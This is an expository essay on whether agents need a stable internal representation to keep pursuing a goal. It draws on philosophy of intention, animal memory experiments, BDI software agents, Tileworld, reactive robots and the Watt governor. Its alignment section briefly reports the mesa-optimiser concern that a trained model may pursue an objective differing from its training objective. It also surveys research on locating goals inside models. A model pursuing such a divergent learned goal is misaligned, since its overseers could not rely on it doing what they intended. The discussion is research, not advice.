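# Whether an agent needs a stable internal representation to keep pursuing a goal

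## What it means for a goal to persist, and where it could be kept

Animals, robots and AI systems can pursue the same goal through many steps and under changing conditions. Researchers disagree about what makes this possible. Some philosophers hold that the agent must have a lasting inner state that represents the goal. Others hold that persistence can come from interaction between the agent and its environment. Still others hold that goals are something observers attribute to the agent. The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because it determines whether inspecting a system's internals could reveal what it will pursue.

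In a simple example, someone tells a robot at the start of a long, blank corridor which way to turn at the far end, then gives it no further help. The robot drives for several minutes between identical walls, reaches a T-shaped junction and turns the correct way. What must have been true of the robot during the drive?

Psychologists study short-term memory in animals with tasks that put a delay between a cue and the response to it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes the machine-learning version, the T-maze, as a classic memory test and traces it to Bakker's 2001 work. The agent starts in one of two hallways, learns which one from its first observation, and gets no reminder before the junction. In the formal version of the task in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), a reactive agent, whose action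 depends only on its current observation, can do no better than guess.

### What counts as persistence

Goal persistence means continuing towards one outcome despite delays, obstacles and changed conditions, by new means where needed, until the agent reaches the outcome or gives it up for a reason. An observer can test for it from behaviour, without examining the agent's internals. For example, a robot whose goal is to take the left-hand passage should recover if it is pushed off course, look for another route if the corridor is blocked, and resume if it is interrupted. Once it has made the turn, it should stop rather than keep turning left at every junction.

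Much of this comes from an older account of goal-directed processes. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, credit Sommerhoff (1950) and the philosopher Ernest Nagel (1979) with identifying two features of these processes, persistence and plasticity. A homing torpedo is persistent if it returns to a path towards the target ship after the noise of passing whales draws it off course. It is plastic if it can find the ship from the south as well as from the west. Goal persistence in the sense above includes both features.

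Lee and McShea devised measures of the two marks, persistence and plasticity. They score persistence by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. They score plasticity by how much the entity's path lengthens as it starts further away, compared with the path of one that heads straight for the goal. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that its two components are partly independent.

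Such measures require a known goal, which can be hard to identify from behaviour. Halfway along the corridor, a left-bound robot and a right-bound robot are both driving straight ahead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, makes the general point that many different goals can fit the same observed behaviour. To tell them apart, observers have to arrange a situation in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions, which in the corridor happens only at the junction.

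Stopping can also be a mark of goal-directed activity, and the marine biologist Russell (2018) lists it first in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, an abridged chapter from a 1945 book. A beetle on its back struggles to right itself but stops if someone gives it an object to cling to. It has not completed its usual movements, so the end of the struggle seems to depend on the outcome rather than the movements. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also count coherently abandoning a goal as a proper way to stop pursuing it. By that standard, a robot that turns back because the left-hand passage is bricked up has not failed to persist.

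Persisting in a goal differs from repeating a behaviour, although the two can look alike for long periods. Lee and McShea note that in the study of random walks, "persistence" means continuing in the same direction. A bacterium swimming steadily away from its food would be highly persistent by that definition and not at all persistent by theirs. Russell describes a pair of sparrows that rebuilt their nest in his roof gutter each time it disappeared, as an example of persistence that can be stereotyped and unintelligent. By contrast, the single-celled animal *Stentor* varies its response to a stream of irritating particles. It bends away, then reverses the current around its mouth, then contracts into its tube, and then breaks loose and swims off.

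Okasha describes a sharper test from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for a reward and separately make the reward unattractive to it. If the rat still presses the lever, Dickinson classes the pressing as habit, so repetition here counts as evidence against a goal. The equivalent test for the robot is to change the instruction between runs, since a robot that always turns left would pass half the trials by luck.

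Passing such tests does not settle what is going on inside a system. Bedau objects in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl meets Nagel's two conditions, because it returns to the bottom after a push and gets there from any side. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system, but Bedau describes slightly more complicated pendulums that meet the successive versions of this requirement and still have no goal. The fuller list of signs is better at excluding the marble, which would stop at a barrier instead of going round it. But detours can mislead too. *Portia* spiders appear to scan the terrain and plan before taking roundabout routes to their prey, losing sight of it on the way. According to experiments that Okasha cites, they follow a rule of thumb about whether horizontal lines are in view.

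### Terms for what is inside

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its actions from its observations and any memory it has. In a neural network, the policy depends on the weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the agent acts. An internal state is anything inside the agent that changes as it acts and carries information from one step to the next.

A representation is an internal state that guides behaviour because it stands for something. Correlation alone is not enough. Suppose one of the robot's circuits happens to run slightly warmer after an instruction to turn left. An engineer could infer the instruction from the temperature, but the warmth represents nothing for the robot unless the robot's steering depends on it. A realiser is the physical or computational state that plays the role of a mental state, such as an intention. For example,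 a pattern of activity in the robot's controller might play the role of intending to turn left.

Some definitions of "goal" already require an internal representation. In writing on how people give up goals, the psychologist Kappes follows Austin and Vancouver in defining goals as "internal representations of desired states". By that definition, an agent without internal representations has no goals, however reliably it reaches a particular outcome. Treating goal persistence as a description of behaviour leaves open whether an agent needs such representations.

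The debate also tends to merge three kinds of information that an agent might hold:

- A representation of the goal specifies the end, in this case a left turn.
- A memory of progress records what the agent has already done, such as how far it has driven or which detour it has tried.
- A world model is information from which one could predict the effects of the agent's actions, such as a map of the maze.

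The robot could manage with the goal alone, because it can tell when to turn by seeing the junction. It could also have a perfect map and no tendency to go anywhere in particular.

Experiments can help distinguish signs of a goal from records of the past. In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021), a simulated robot ran a maze with four reward sites. On the stretches before a junction, the researchers tested whether activity in the robot's network predicted the path it was about to take. On the return stretches, they tested whether the activity predicted the path it had just taken. Activity that predicts only the path just taken is a record of the past and gives no sign of a goal.

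*Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (2020) shows why a remembered cue is not, on its own, evidence of a goal. The researchers first trained a network to predict the wall colours an agent would see in a maze, where a low tone meant that the agent would turn left and a high tone that it would turn right. To predict the walls after the turn, the network had to remember the tone for several steps, and it formed a map of the maze in the process. At this stage the remembered tone served only to predict what the agent would see. The agent did not have to navigate to a reward on the side the tone indicated until later.

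### Five places to keep a goal

The instruction to turn left has to be kept somewhere while the agent travels from the start of the corridor to the junction. It could be kept in at least five places, each vulnerable to a different kind of interference.

| Place | What it would look like in the corridor | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Training has built in a left turn | A new instruction, which would have no effect |
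| Changing internal activity | A signal set at the start keeps circulating in the controller | Resetting the controller halfway |
| Text or signals supplied again at each step | A display shows "left" throughout the drive | Switching off the display |
| Marks in the environment | The robot draws a chalk line along the left-hand wall as it goes | Wiping the wall |
| Bodily position | The robot keeps close to the left-hand wall | Moving it to the middle, facing straight ahead |

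Someone who examined only the controller might find the instruction in the first two cases. In the other three they could miss it altogether.

**Fixed weights** suit a goal that never varies. If the instruction changes from run to run, fixed weights can hold at most the general rule of turning the way the instruction indicated. In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism* (2002), Ziemke and Thieme noted that weights usually serve as long-term memory and activity as short-term memory. In their simulated robot, however, one network steered and a second could reset the first one's weights during the run. Weights that change this way carry information from step to step, so they count as internal state.

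It is harder to say whether the weights represent anything. In the most difficult maze, the robot passed two lights before the first junction and changed its weights once per run. In three of the four arrangements of lights, a nearby wall triggered the change, not a light. Ziemke and Thieme conclude that the new weights anticipate future behaviour and do not represent the lights. This is a reason to deny that the weights are a memory of the lights, but a weaker reason to deny that they represent a goal, since a goal concerns what is still to come.

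The more familiar place to keep a goal is in **changing internal activity**. Ziemke and Thieme describe a robot that Meeden trained in 1996 to alternate between approaching a light and turning away from it. Its input didn't indicate which it should currently be doing, so identical light readings called for opposite actions, a problem known as aliasing. The robot solved this by feeding its own activity back into the network. As a parallel in animals, *Comparative Overview of Visuospatial Working Memory in Monkeys and Rats* describes rats that saw a light on the left or right, waited about two seconds with their heads fixed, and then had to lick on the same side. After two or three weeks of training, they got over 80% of trials right, and one neuron in the prefrontal cortex fired more during the wait on "left" trials. This correlation does not by itself show that the neuron's activity guided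 the lick.

**Repeated text or signals** let an agent follow an instruction without storing it. A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of the goal as input alongside its observations. Language-model agents often work similarly. The surrounding software passes the original instructions back to the model at each step, so the text persists whether or not anything inside the model does.

Marks in the environment can replace some of an agent's memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that the agent made another particular observation earlier, as a folded page shows a reader where they stopped. The paper proves that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about what the agent will observe next. It also reports an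 experiment in which simple learning agents were trained to find a location on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent that could see the shortest path marked out, with 16 adjustable weights per action, collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. However, the experiment measures memory by the number of weights available for learning, and the experimenters supplied the path. It therefore shows that marks can reduce what an agent has to learn, but not that an agent can leave itself a note about a changing instruction.

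**Bodily position** is the easiest store to overlook. In Ziemke and Thieme's simplest maze, the robot solved the task even though it never changed its weights and remained purely reactive. When the light appeared on the left, it followed the left wall round to the goal. Otherwise it drove on to the far wall and turned right. The controller settings were the same in both cases, so the difference must have been in the robot's position and heading. An agent in the formal T-maze can't use position this way, because its corridor is made of abstract cells and has no sides to keep to.

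Rats may do something similar. *The BACHD Rat Model of Huntington Disease Shows Signs of Fronto-Striatal Dysfunction* reports that at the longest delays, correct choices were associated with a preference for the correct lever that lasted throughout the delay. Experimenters often treat this as a nuisance. In *Age-Related Declines in Prefrontal Cortical Expression of Metabotropic Glutamate Receptors*, the rats had to keep poking their noses into a food trough during the delay, partly to discourage them from waiting in front of a lever instead of remembering it.

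A goal can also be spread over several of these places. In another of Ziemke and Thieme's mazes, a light on the left switched the robot to new weights that made it drift diagonally down the corridor. The angle at which it reached the far wall depended on where the drift had begun, and the robot used that angle to choose its first turn. The instruction was therefore held partly in the weights and partly in the robot's position.

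### Two meanings of "stable"

The claim that a goal needs a stable inner state to persist can mean two things. On the stricter reading, the same state must last, so the pattern of activity that the instruction sets up at the start of the corridor must still be there at the junction. On the looser reading, the inner states may change as long as they keep the same role. For example, one group of units might carry "left" for the first minute and then pass it to a different group for the second, and each group could produce a left turn if the agent reached the junction early.

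A researcher who inspected the robot for one constant pattern would find it if the goal persisted in the stricter sense. If the goal persisted only in the looser sense, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the robot had forgotten its instruction, and would have to work out what each passing state does to find the goal.

A representation that is stable in either sense must still change when the goal changes. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors with a new cue at the start of each one. The agent has to remember each cue until the junction and then overwrite it with the next. An agent that could only retain the first cue would choose correctly at later junctions only when the new cue happened to match it.

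## The case that intentions need a stable inner state

Philosophers who hold that a goal needs a lasting inner state often argue from intentions. To intend something is to have settled on doing it, now or later. A traveller who settles on Friday on flying home on Sunday will eat, sleep and see friends in between, and the plan usually survives all of it. The argument that a lasting inner state must be responsible has four premises and a conclusion:

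1. An intention guides an agent's conduct from the time the agent forms it until the agent carries it out or drops it.
2. During that time the agent's circumstances and bodily movements change, while the end stays the same.
3. Something that stays constant must explain why the end stays the same.
4. The agent's surroundings do not stay constant.
5. Therefore the constant thing is inside the agent: a realiser of the intention that lasts as long as the intention does.

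Premises 1 and 2 do little more than describe goal persistence. Premises 3 and 4 are much easier to challenge.

One objection to premise 4 is that the surroundings may change in most respects while the relevant part stays constant. The robot in the corridor could read "left" off a display throughout its drive, and the traveller has a ticket and a calendar entry. Schurger and Uithol (2015), in *Nowhere and Everywhere*, argue that voluntary actions arise from a web of causes with no central origin, and that the web may extend beyond the central nervous system. A defender of premise 4 can reply that a calendar entry does nothing until someone reads it and acts on it. But this requires only a general habit inside the traveller of doing what the calendar says. The same habit would get the traveller to a dental appointment, so it does not represent the flight.

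Premise 3 is an inference from a constant effect to a constant cause. But if the inner state is stable only in the looser sense, it could be a chain of different states, just as guards on successive shifts can watch a building all night.

Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014), in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain*, reject the stricter reading, which holds that an intention is a discrete state with clearly bounded content and one identifiable role, and that no other process modifies it during the action. On this reading, the intention to eat an apple has the same content whatever the colour of the apple and whatever room the person is in. Uithol and colleagues reply that activity in the prefrontal cortex keeps changing with the task and the setting, and that a clear-cut action can result from a process with no clear-cut states.

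A version of premise 3 can allow some change. Schöner (2019) proposes that attractors in the activity of neural populations represent mental states. An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Individual neurons could therefore fluctuate while the overall pattern stayed stable despite changes in the agent's sensory input and movement. Only experiments can show whether brains hold intentions this way.

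### Bratman's planning theory

The best-known account of what intentions do comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions for the future when they could decide everything at the time. He gives two answers. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate, both with each other and across their own activities. Intentions serve these purposes in three ways:

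- **They resist reconsideration.** Once people have settled a question, they normally leave it settled unless something relevant changes.
- **They prompt means-end reasoning.** An intention to fly on Sunday raises the question of how to get to the airport.
- **They screen out rival options.** The afternoon limousine is ruled out if the traveller also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. Only a cab or a bus after the meeting remains, and the traveller need compare only those two for speed, convenience and cost.

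The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report", a judgement of what seems best given present beliefs. Bratman thinks this understates how much intentions resist change. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans for the evening. Even if the person would change plans on reflection, the benefit may not justify the time and disruption, so buying the ticket anyway can be reasonable. Habit, rather than deliberation, usually determines whether people reconsider, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they serve the person's desires in the long run.

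Experiments suggest that people hold on to goals in roughly this way. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews a study in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Both adults and children who chose first tended to keep their choice after learning the costs. They had not yet invested anything, so reluctance to waste past investment can't explain their persistence. In another study, people working towards a goal increasingly ignored information about alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value. People can also hold rigidly to a goal while changing how they pursue it. For example, a cook who finds the local shop out of lasagne sheets may drive to another shop before considering a different recipe.

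These findings support Bratman's description of how intentions behave. But they can't show that goals must be representations, because Holton and colleagues, like Kappes, include representation in their definition of a goal.

Bratman describes his aim as articulating a "nexus of roles and norms". The norms require people to keep their plans consistent and to work out the means to their ends in time. People can violate these norms, and the norms do not specify what is in the brain. The roles come closer to a claim about inner states, since something must resist reconsideration and screen out options. But inferring a lasting physical state from a role requires the further premise that the same state plays the role from beginning to end, which the planning theory does not supply.

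Some of an intention's stability may come from a person's general habits rather than from the intention itself. If habits determine when a person reconsiders plans, the same habits can stabilize both a plan to fly on Sunday and a plan to have dinner on Tuesday. Something must still specify which plans the habits apply to. It could be one enduring state, a series of states, or, as some of Bratman's critics hold, a combination of beliefs and desires.

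Bratman assumed, for simplicity, that people abandon intentions only by reconsidering them, though he acknowledged that in an earthquake he might just drop his intention to play bridge that night. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) argues that such cases are common in unstable environments, such as travel, business and politics, and that good planners prepare for them. A traveller who planned to visit Japan as part of a larger plan to see Asia can respond to a tsunami by arranging a trip to Singapore. A businessman who has prepared only for a merger loses heavily when the other company pulls out.

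Makowski also distinguishes inertia, a tendency to stay in the same state unless something intervenes, from stability, which can result from active processes, including ones that revise a plan. If an intention persisted by inertia, its natural realiser would be a single enduring state. If active revision keeps a larger aim going, the smaller intentions under it can be dropped or replaced, along with whatever realises them, as when the trip to Asia survives the loss of the intention to visit Japan.

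### A persistent goal in logic and software

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of Bratman's theory into formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They define a persistent goal as follows:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

- **x** is the agent, and **p** is the outcome.
- **¬** means "not", **∧** means "and", and **∨** means "or".
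- **LATER p** means that p is false now but will be true at some later time.
- **GOAL(x, LATER p)** means that p comes about later in every future that x has chosen.
- **BEL(x, ¬p)** means that x believes p is currently false.
- **□¬p** means that p will never be true.
- **BEFORE(A, B)** means that if B ever happens, A happens first.

Cohen and Levesque called an agent fanatically committed to a goal p if it has chosen p, believes that p does not yet hold, and will not give p up before coming to believe either that p is true or that it never will be. They also defined a weaker form of commitment, in which the agent may drop the goal if it comes to believe that some further condition, such as its reason for having the goal, is false.

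If p is "the robot is in the left-hand passage", a robot that turns back because it believes the passage is permanently blocked satisfies the definition, but one that forgets its instruction does not. The earthquake case is less clear. Under the strict definition, Bratman had a persistent goal of playing bridge only if he came to believe the game was impossible before he dropped the goal. Under the weaker definition, he could also drop it if he came to believe that some condition for playing no longer held.

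The definition constrains what an agent believes and chooses over time, but doesn't specify what goes on inside it. In Cohen and Levesque's possible-worlds interpretation, an agent believes whatever is true in every world compatible with its beliefs, and its goals are whatever is true in every world it has chosen. Either one enduring state or a series of different states could satisfy the definition.

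Software designers used similar ideas to build belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that keep separate records of beliefs, desires and intentions. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff set out several rules for commitment in 1991. Under blind commitment, an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. Under single-minded commitment, it also drops an intention it believes it can no longer achieve. The second rule closely matches the two conditions for dropping a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's strict definition.

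Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes IRMA, an early design that Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack outlined in 1988. It has four data structures: beliefs, desires, a library of known plans, and intentions organised into plans. The state that realises an intention is easy to find in such a program because the programmers put it there. IRMA shows that a stored inner state can produce goal persistence, but not that every persistent agent needs one, since a network that learns from experience may find another solution.

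Some philosophers argue that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this hardly matters for designing artificial agents, because intentions and mere desires play different roles in the design. That is a good reason for an engineer to store them separately, but it isn't evidence about how an agent keeps its goals if nobody designed it that way.

### How much commitment pays

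Researchers tested the value of commitment in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes, and new holes appear while it works. One way to choose a hole was to calculate its "likely value":

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + 2·dist(h, t₁) + … + 2·dist(h, tₙ))

Here h is the hole, a is the agent, and t₁ to tₙ are the tiles needed to fill the hole. Suppose a 60-point hole is six steps from the agent and needs two tiles, which are one and two steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 60 / (6 + 2 + 4) = 5.

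David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld in 1991 to compare three kinds of agent. In Cariani's account, a cautious agent reconsidered its plans at every clock tick, an intermediate agent did so after a fixed number of ticks greater than one, and a bold agent did so only after completing its current intention. Bold agents performed better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, while cautious agents performed best when it changed very fast.

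Suppose that each step and each round of deliberation takes one tick, and that the chosen hole is ten steps away. A bold agent, which deliberates only once, arrives after 11 ticks, while a cautious agent, which deliberates before every step, arrives after 20. If the hole lasts 15 ticks, only the bold agent reaches it in time. But if the hole disappears after the agent's second step, the bold agent still takes the remaining eight steps, while the cautious agent can change course at its next deliberation. Resisting reconsideration therefore helps only when deliberation takes enough time, and the world changes slowly enough, to justify it.

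The cautious agent is also a problem for the argument that persistence needs a lasting realiser. It decides afresh at every tick, so it need not remember its previous choice, yet it may head for the same hole all the way. Suppose the agent fills a hole just by walking to it and ranks holes by points divided by distance. Two 60-point holes lie 10 steps to the east and 12 steps to the west, so their values are 6 and 5. After the agent takes four steps east, the values are 10 and 3.75. Each step east widens the gap between the two values, so the agent keeps going east without storing a decision to do so.

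Makowski lists a similar "snowball effect" among Bratman's reasons why intentions are stable. Acting on an intention can change the world in ways that make it more sensible to continue. In this example, only the general rule for ranking holes needs to last inside the agent, and its position on the grid keeps it heading for the same hole. However, the agent would switch as soon as a slightly better hole appeared, so it lacks the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman treats as a defining feature of intention. An agent can therefore sometimes persist towards a target without an intention in Bratman's sense.

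Most agents need a policy between never reconsidering and reconsidering all the time. IRMA ignores options that conflict with its current plans unless a component called the filter override lets one through for deliberation. Cariani stresses that this check must take less effort than deliberation itself, since otherwise the agent could deliberate about everything.

Pollack and Ringuette's agent deliberated again when a new hole's score exceeded the current hole's by more than a set amount. In a later rule, Martijn Schut and colleagues divided the agent's average distance from any location on the board by the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated. If the result was greater than the distance to the intended hole, the agent kept going. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, for example, it would continue towards a hole three steps away but reconsider if the hole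 were eight steps away.

Cariani objects that the first rule is too closely tied to Tileworld and that the second relies on rather arbitrary measures. Comparing the overall desirability of every option would be more general, but it would cost almost as much as deliberation. Cariani instead proposes that an agent should reconsider when

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

for at least one factor i. Here dᵢ measures how good an option is in one respect, such as its points or its closeness, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. The agent uses only factors that it already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. If the threshold for points is 3, an agent heading for a 4-point hole ignores a new 6-point hole but reconsiders when a 10-point hole appears. Even then, it may decide to keep its original plan. Cariani calls for simulations to compare this proposal with its rivals.

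### Coherence and robust success

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, argues more directly from behaviour to inner representations. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for an agent to represent a goal. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett think the right pattern of behaviour is enough, while realists think the agent must have real internal representations that it uses in its processing.

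Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that instrumentalist accounts already require some coherence among an agent's goals, because they attribute goals on the basis of coherent behaviour. Realist accounts don't require this, since a system could contain several genuine representations of goals that constantly work against each other. Shea therefore thinks a realist account of agency should also require mechanisms that keep an agent's representations coherent.

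In an April 2026 summary of the paper, Shea gives the example of wanting both food and social status. Someone at a buffet may hold back because friends would disapprove of gorging. A person who favoured food at one moment and status at the next would keep undermining both aims. Shea argues that the need for coherence grows as an agent's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex. Engineers building AI agents will therefore have to make them capable of consistency, by design or through training.

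This argument requires an agent to trade its goals off against each other in a relatively stable way, which is different from having a lasting intention. A network's fixed weights could keep those trade-offs stable even if no single state lasted as long as any particular intention.

Realists also need a reason to think that an agent has inner representations. In a reply to critics, Shea describes a standard form of explanation in cognitive science, in which correct representation explains successful behaviour. An outcome counts as a success only if the system produces it robustly, in response to different inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. A history must also explain why the system tends to produce that outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the organism's survival. These conditions exclude Bedau's marble in a bowl.

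Robust success is evidence of representation because it needs a common explanation. Suppose a robot reaches the left-hand passage from many starting positions, making different movements each time. A list of motor commands would explain each run separately. An inner state that tracks the robot's distance from the junction and guides its steering could explain all the runs together. It could also explain failures, since the robot should turn in the wrong place if the state misrepresented the distance.

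In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan objects that explanations in cognitive science do not strictly need representational content. She argues that Shea's account must appeal to pragmatic considerations to settle exactly what a state represents, and that content plays a heuristic role even in that account.

Even if robust success shows that an agent has representations, it doesn't show that they include a lasting representation of the goal. The robot's inner state might represent only the distance to the junction, while fixed connections make the robot turn left when it arrives. The robot might also form a new estimate of the distance at every step and discard the old ones.

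### Explicit goals in AI alignment

Alignment researchers used a related idea to ask what goals a trained network might have. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They called a learned model that does this a mesa-optimiser and warned that its objective might differ from the one used to train it. Their definition excludes objects that merely serve a purpose, such as a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but has no internal search or represented objective.

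Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann gave a less restrictive definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They define a network with internally represented goals as one that represents outcomes its behaviour could influence, predicts which actions would lead to them, and consistently uses these representations to choose actions it predicts will lead to certain favoured outcomes. This definition does not require the network to store its objective in one identifiable place.

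Neither definition requires a changing internal state that lasts throughout a task. An optimiser could keep its objective in its fixed weights and run a new search at every step, carrying nothing over from the previous search.

Later papers examine more closely what would count as finding a goal or an intention in a model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) uses formal causal models to define the intention behind an action in terms of the agent's reasons for choosing it. It shows how to infer intentions from the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents and language models, so the method does not require locating a particular state inside the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) identifies technical and conceptual problems both with behavioural tests for goals and with attempts to find goals in a model's internal states.

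Others compare the states inside language models with philosophical accounts of intention. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams assesses two kinds of representation against five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. Williams finds that the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and examine both the models' internal representations and their dispositions to act.

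*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general method behind such comparisons. Researchers find a candidate state inside a model and check whether it performs the functions that define a belief, a desire or an intention. If it performs the functions of exactly one of these, they classify it as that one. The paper argues that "ecological worries" cast doubt on this use of interpretability tools even in paradigm cases.

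## The case that persistence can arise from interaction with the environment

An agent's surroundings sometimes stay constant enough to keep it on course, contrary to what the argument for a lasting inner state assumes. As long as the agent can sense what it is pursuing, it can keep correcting its course without any record of where it is going. Supporters of this view explain persistence by coupling, the continuous two-way influence between an agent and its environment, and treat the two as one dynamical system.

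### A robot that steers towards a light

Suppose a robot is driving across a dark field towards a distant lamp. It has a light sensor on each side and turns towards the brighter side, faster when the difference is larger. Let e be the heading error, the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the lamp. If the robot turns at a rate proportional to the error, then

de/dt = −k·e, which gives e(t) = e(0)·exp(−kt)

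Here k measures how sharply the robot responds. With k = 0.5 per second, an error of 60 degrees falls to about 8 degrees in four seconds. If someone then knocks the robot 40 degrees further off course, the error jumps to 48 degrees and falls below 7 within another four seconds. Each turn depends only on the current sensor readings, and the robot has no record of the push, its earlier heading or the lamp's position.

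The attractor is an error of zero, so the heading the robot settles on depends on where the lamp is. With the lamp to the north, the robot settles on north. If someone moves the lamp to the east, the robot settles on east with its wiring unchanged. An engineer who examined the controller alone would not find "north" anywhere in it, because the attractor is a property of the robot and the lamp together.

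The wiring inside the robot does have to stay the same. If the engineer swapped the wires from the two sensors, the error would grow instead of shrinking, and the robot would turn away from the lamp. So the wiring holds a general rule, to turn towards light, and the lamp's position determines the direction.

Suppose the lamp goes out after four seconds. Both sensors then read zero, so the robot stops turning and continues 8 degrees off course. If the lamp was 100 metres away, the robot passes it at a distance of about 14 metres. The robot can no longer correct a push of 40 degrees, although someone watching an undisturbed run might not notice for a while. The controller cannot detect this loss either, because the difference between the sensors is also zero when the robot faces the lit lamp exactly.

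To keep correcting its heading in the dark, the robot needs only a compass and one stored number, the lamp's last known bearing. That number would be an internal state representing the goal's direction. Without it, the robot can still resume the pursuit when the lamp comes back on, but it will just as readily pursue a different lamp lit elsewhere.

### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known engineering case against inner models in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He built robots in layers, each of which linked sensing to action and could work without the layers above it. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no central program kept a model of the room or a list of goals to choose from. Brooks concluded that explicit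 models hinder simple intelligence and that it is better "to use the world as its own model". A robot that looks again whenever it needs information doesn't have to keep a map up to date.

Another of the robots, Herbert, collected drink cans. The part that detected cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but it sent the arm no message. The arm began to move when it sensed that the wheels had stopped. Brooks thought this made the robot opportunistic and hard to disrupt, since no part of it depended on expecting what would happen next.

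However, some of Brooks's robots were not purely reactive, since individual modules could have internal states. Allen's third layer picked a distant place to head for, monitored how far the obstacle-avoiding layer had pushed the robot off course, and corrected for this. Brooks showed that a robot can manage without a central model, but Allen still had to retain something about where it had been heading to return to its course after a detour.

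### Van Gelder's governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder uses the example of a steam engine that needs to run at a steady speed although its load and steam pressure vary. One solution would be a device that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the throttle. This device would represent both the actual and the desired speed.

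James Watt's centrifugal governor does the job without any of these steps. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the throttle. When it slows down, the arms drop and the throttle opens. Van Gelder describes the arms with the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)²·cos θ·sin θ − (g/l)·sin θ − r·dθ/dt

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction at the hinges. The angle in turn affects ω through the throttle.

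Van Gelder argues that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed, partly because the two correspond only when the speed is steady. In that case, the governor's equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l·(nω)²). With arms 0.4 metres long, a spindle speed of 7 radians per second gives an angle of 60 degrees, and a speed of 6 gives about 47 degrees. If a heavy load suddenly slows the spindle from 7 to 6, the arms are still near 60 degrees at first, so a speed calculated from their angle would be too high. Van Gelder also argues that representation is too simple a notion for two quantities that continuously affect each other, and that the equations explain the governor without it.

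William Bechtel disagreed in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He argued that the governor's linkage works because the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed, which is how the throttle responds to that speed. A short delay doesn't count against this, since a slow thermometer still represents temperature. Bechtel has the stronger argument on this point because the angle controls the throttle as well as tracking the speed.

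But the disputed state concerns the engine's actual speed. The desired speed, the closest thing the governor has to a goal, does not appear in the equation for the arms. It depends on the weights, the gearing and how the linkage meets the valve, so an engineer who wants a different speed has to adjust those parts. The governor therefore supports a narrower conclusion than van Gelder's, namely that a system can hold to a fixed target without a changing internal state that represents it.

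### Guidance by a field

Daniel McShea, a biologist and philosopher, gives a general account of such cases in *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012). He proposes that a goal-directed entity moves within a larger field that guides it. For a bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient around its food, and for a homing torpedo, it is the sound spreading from the target ship.

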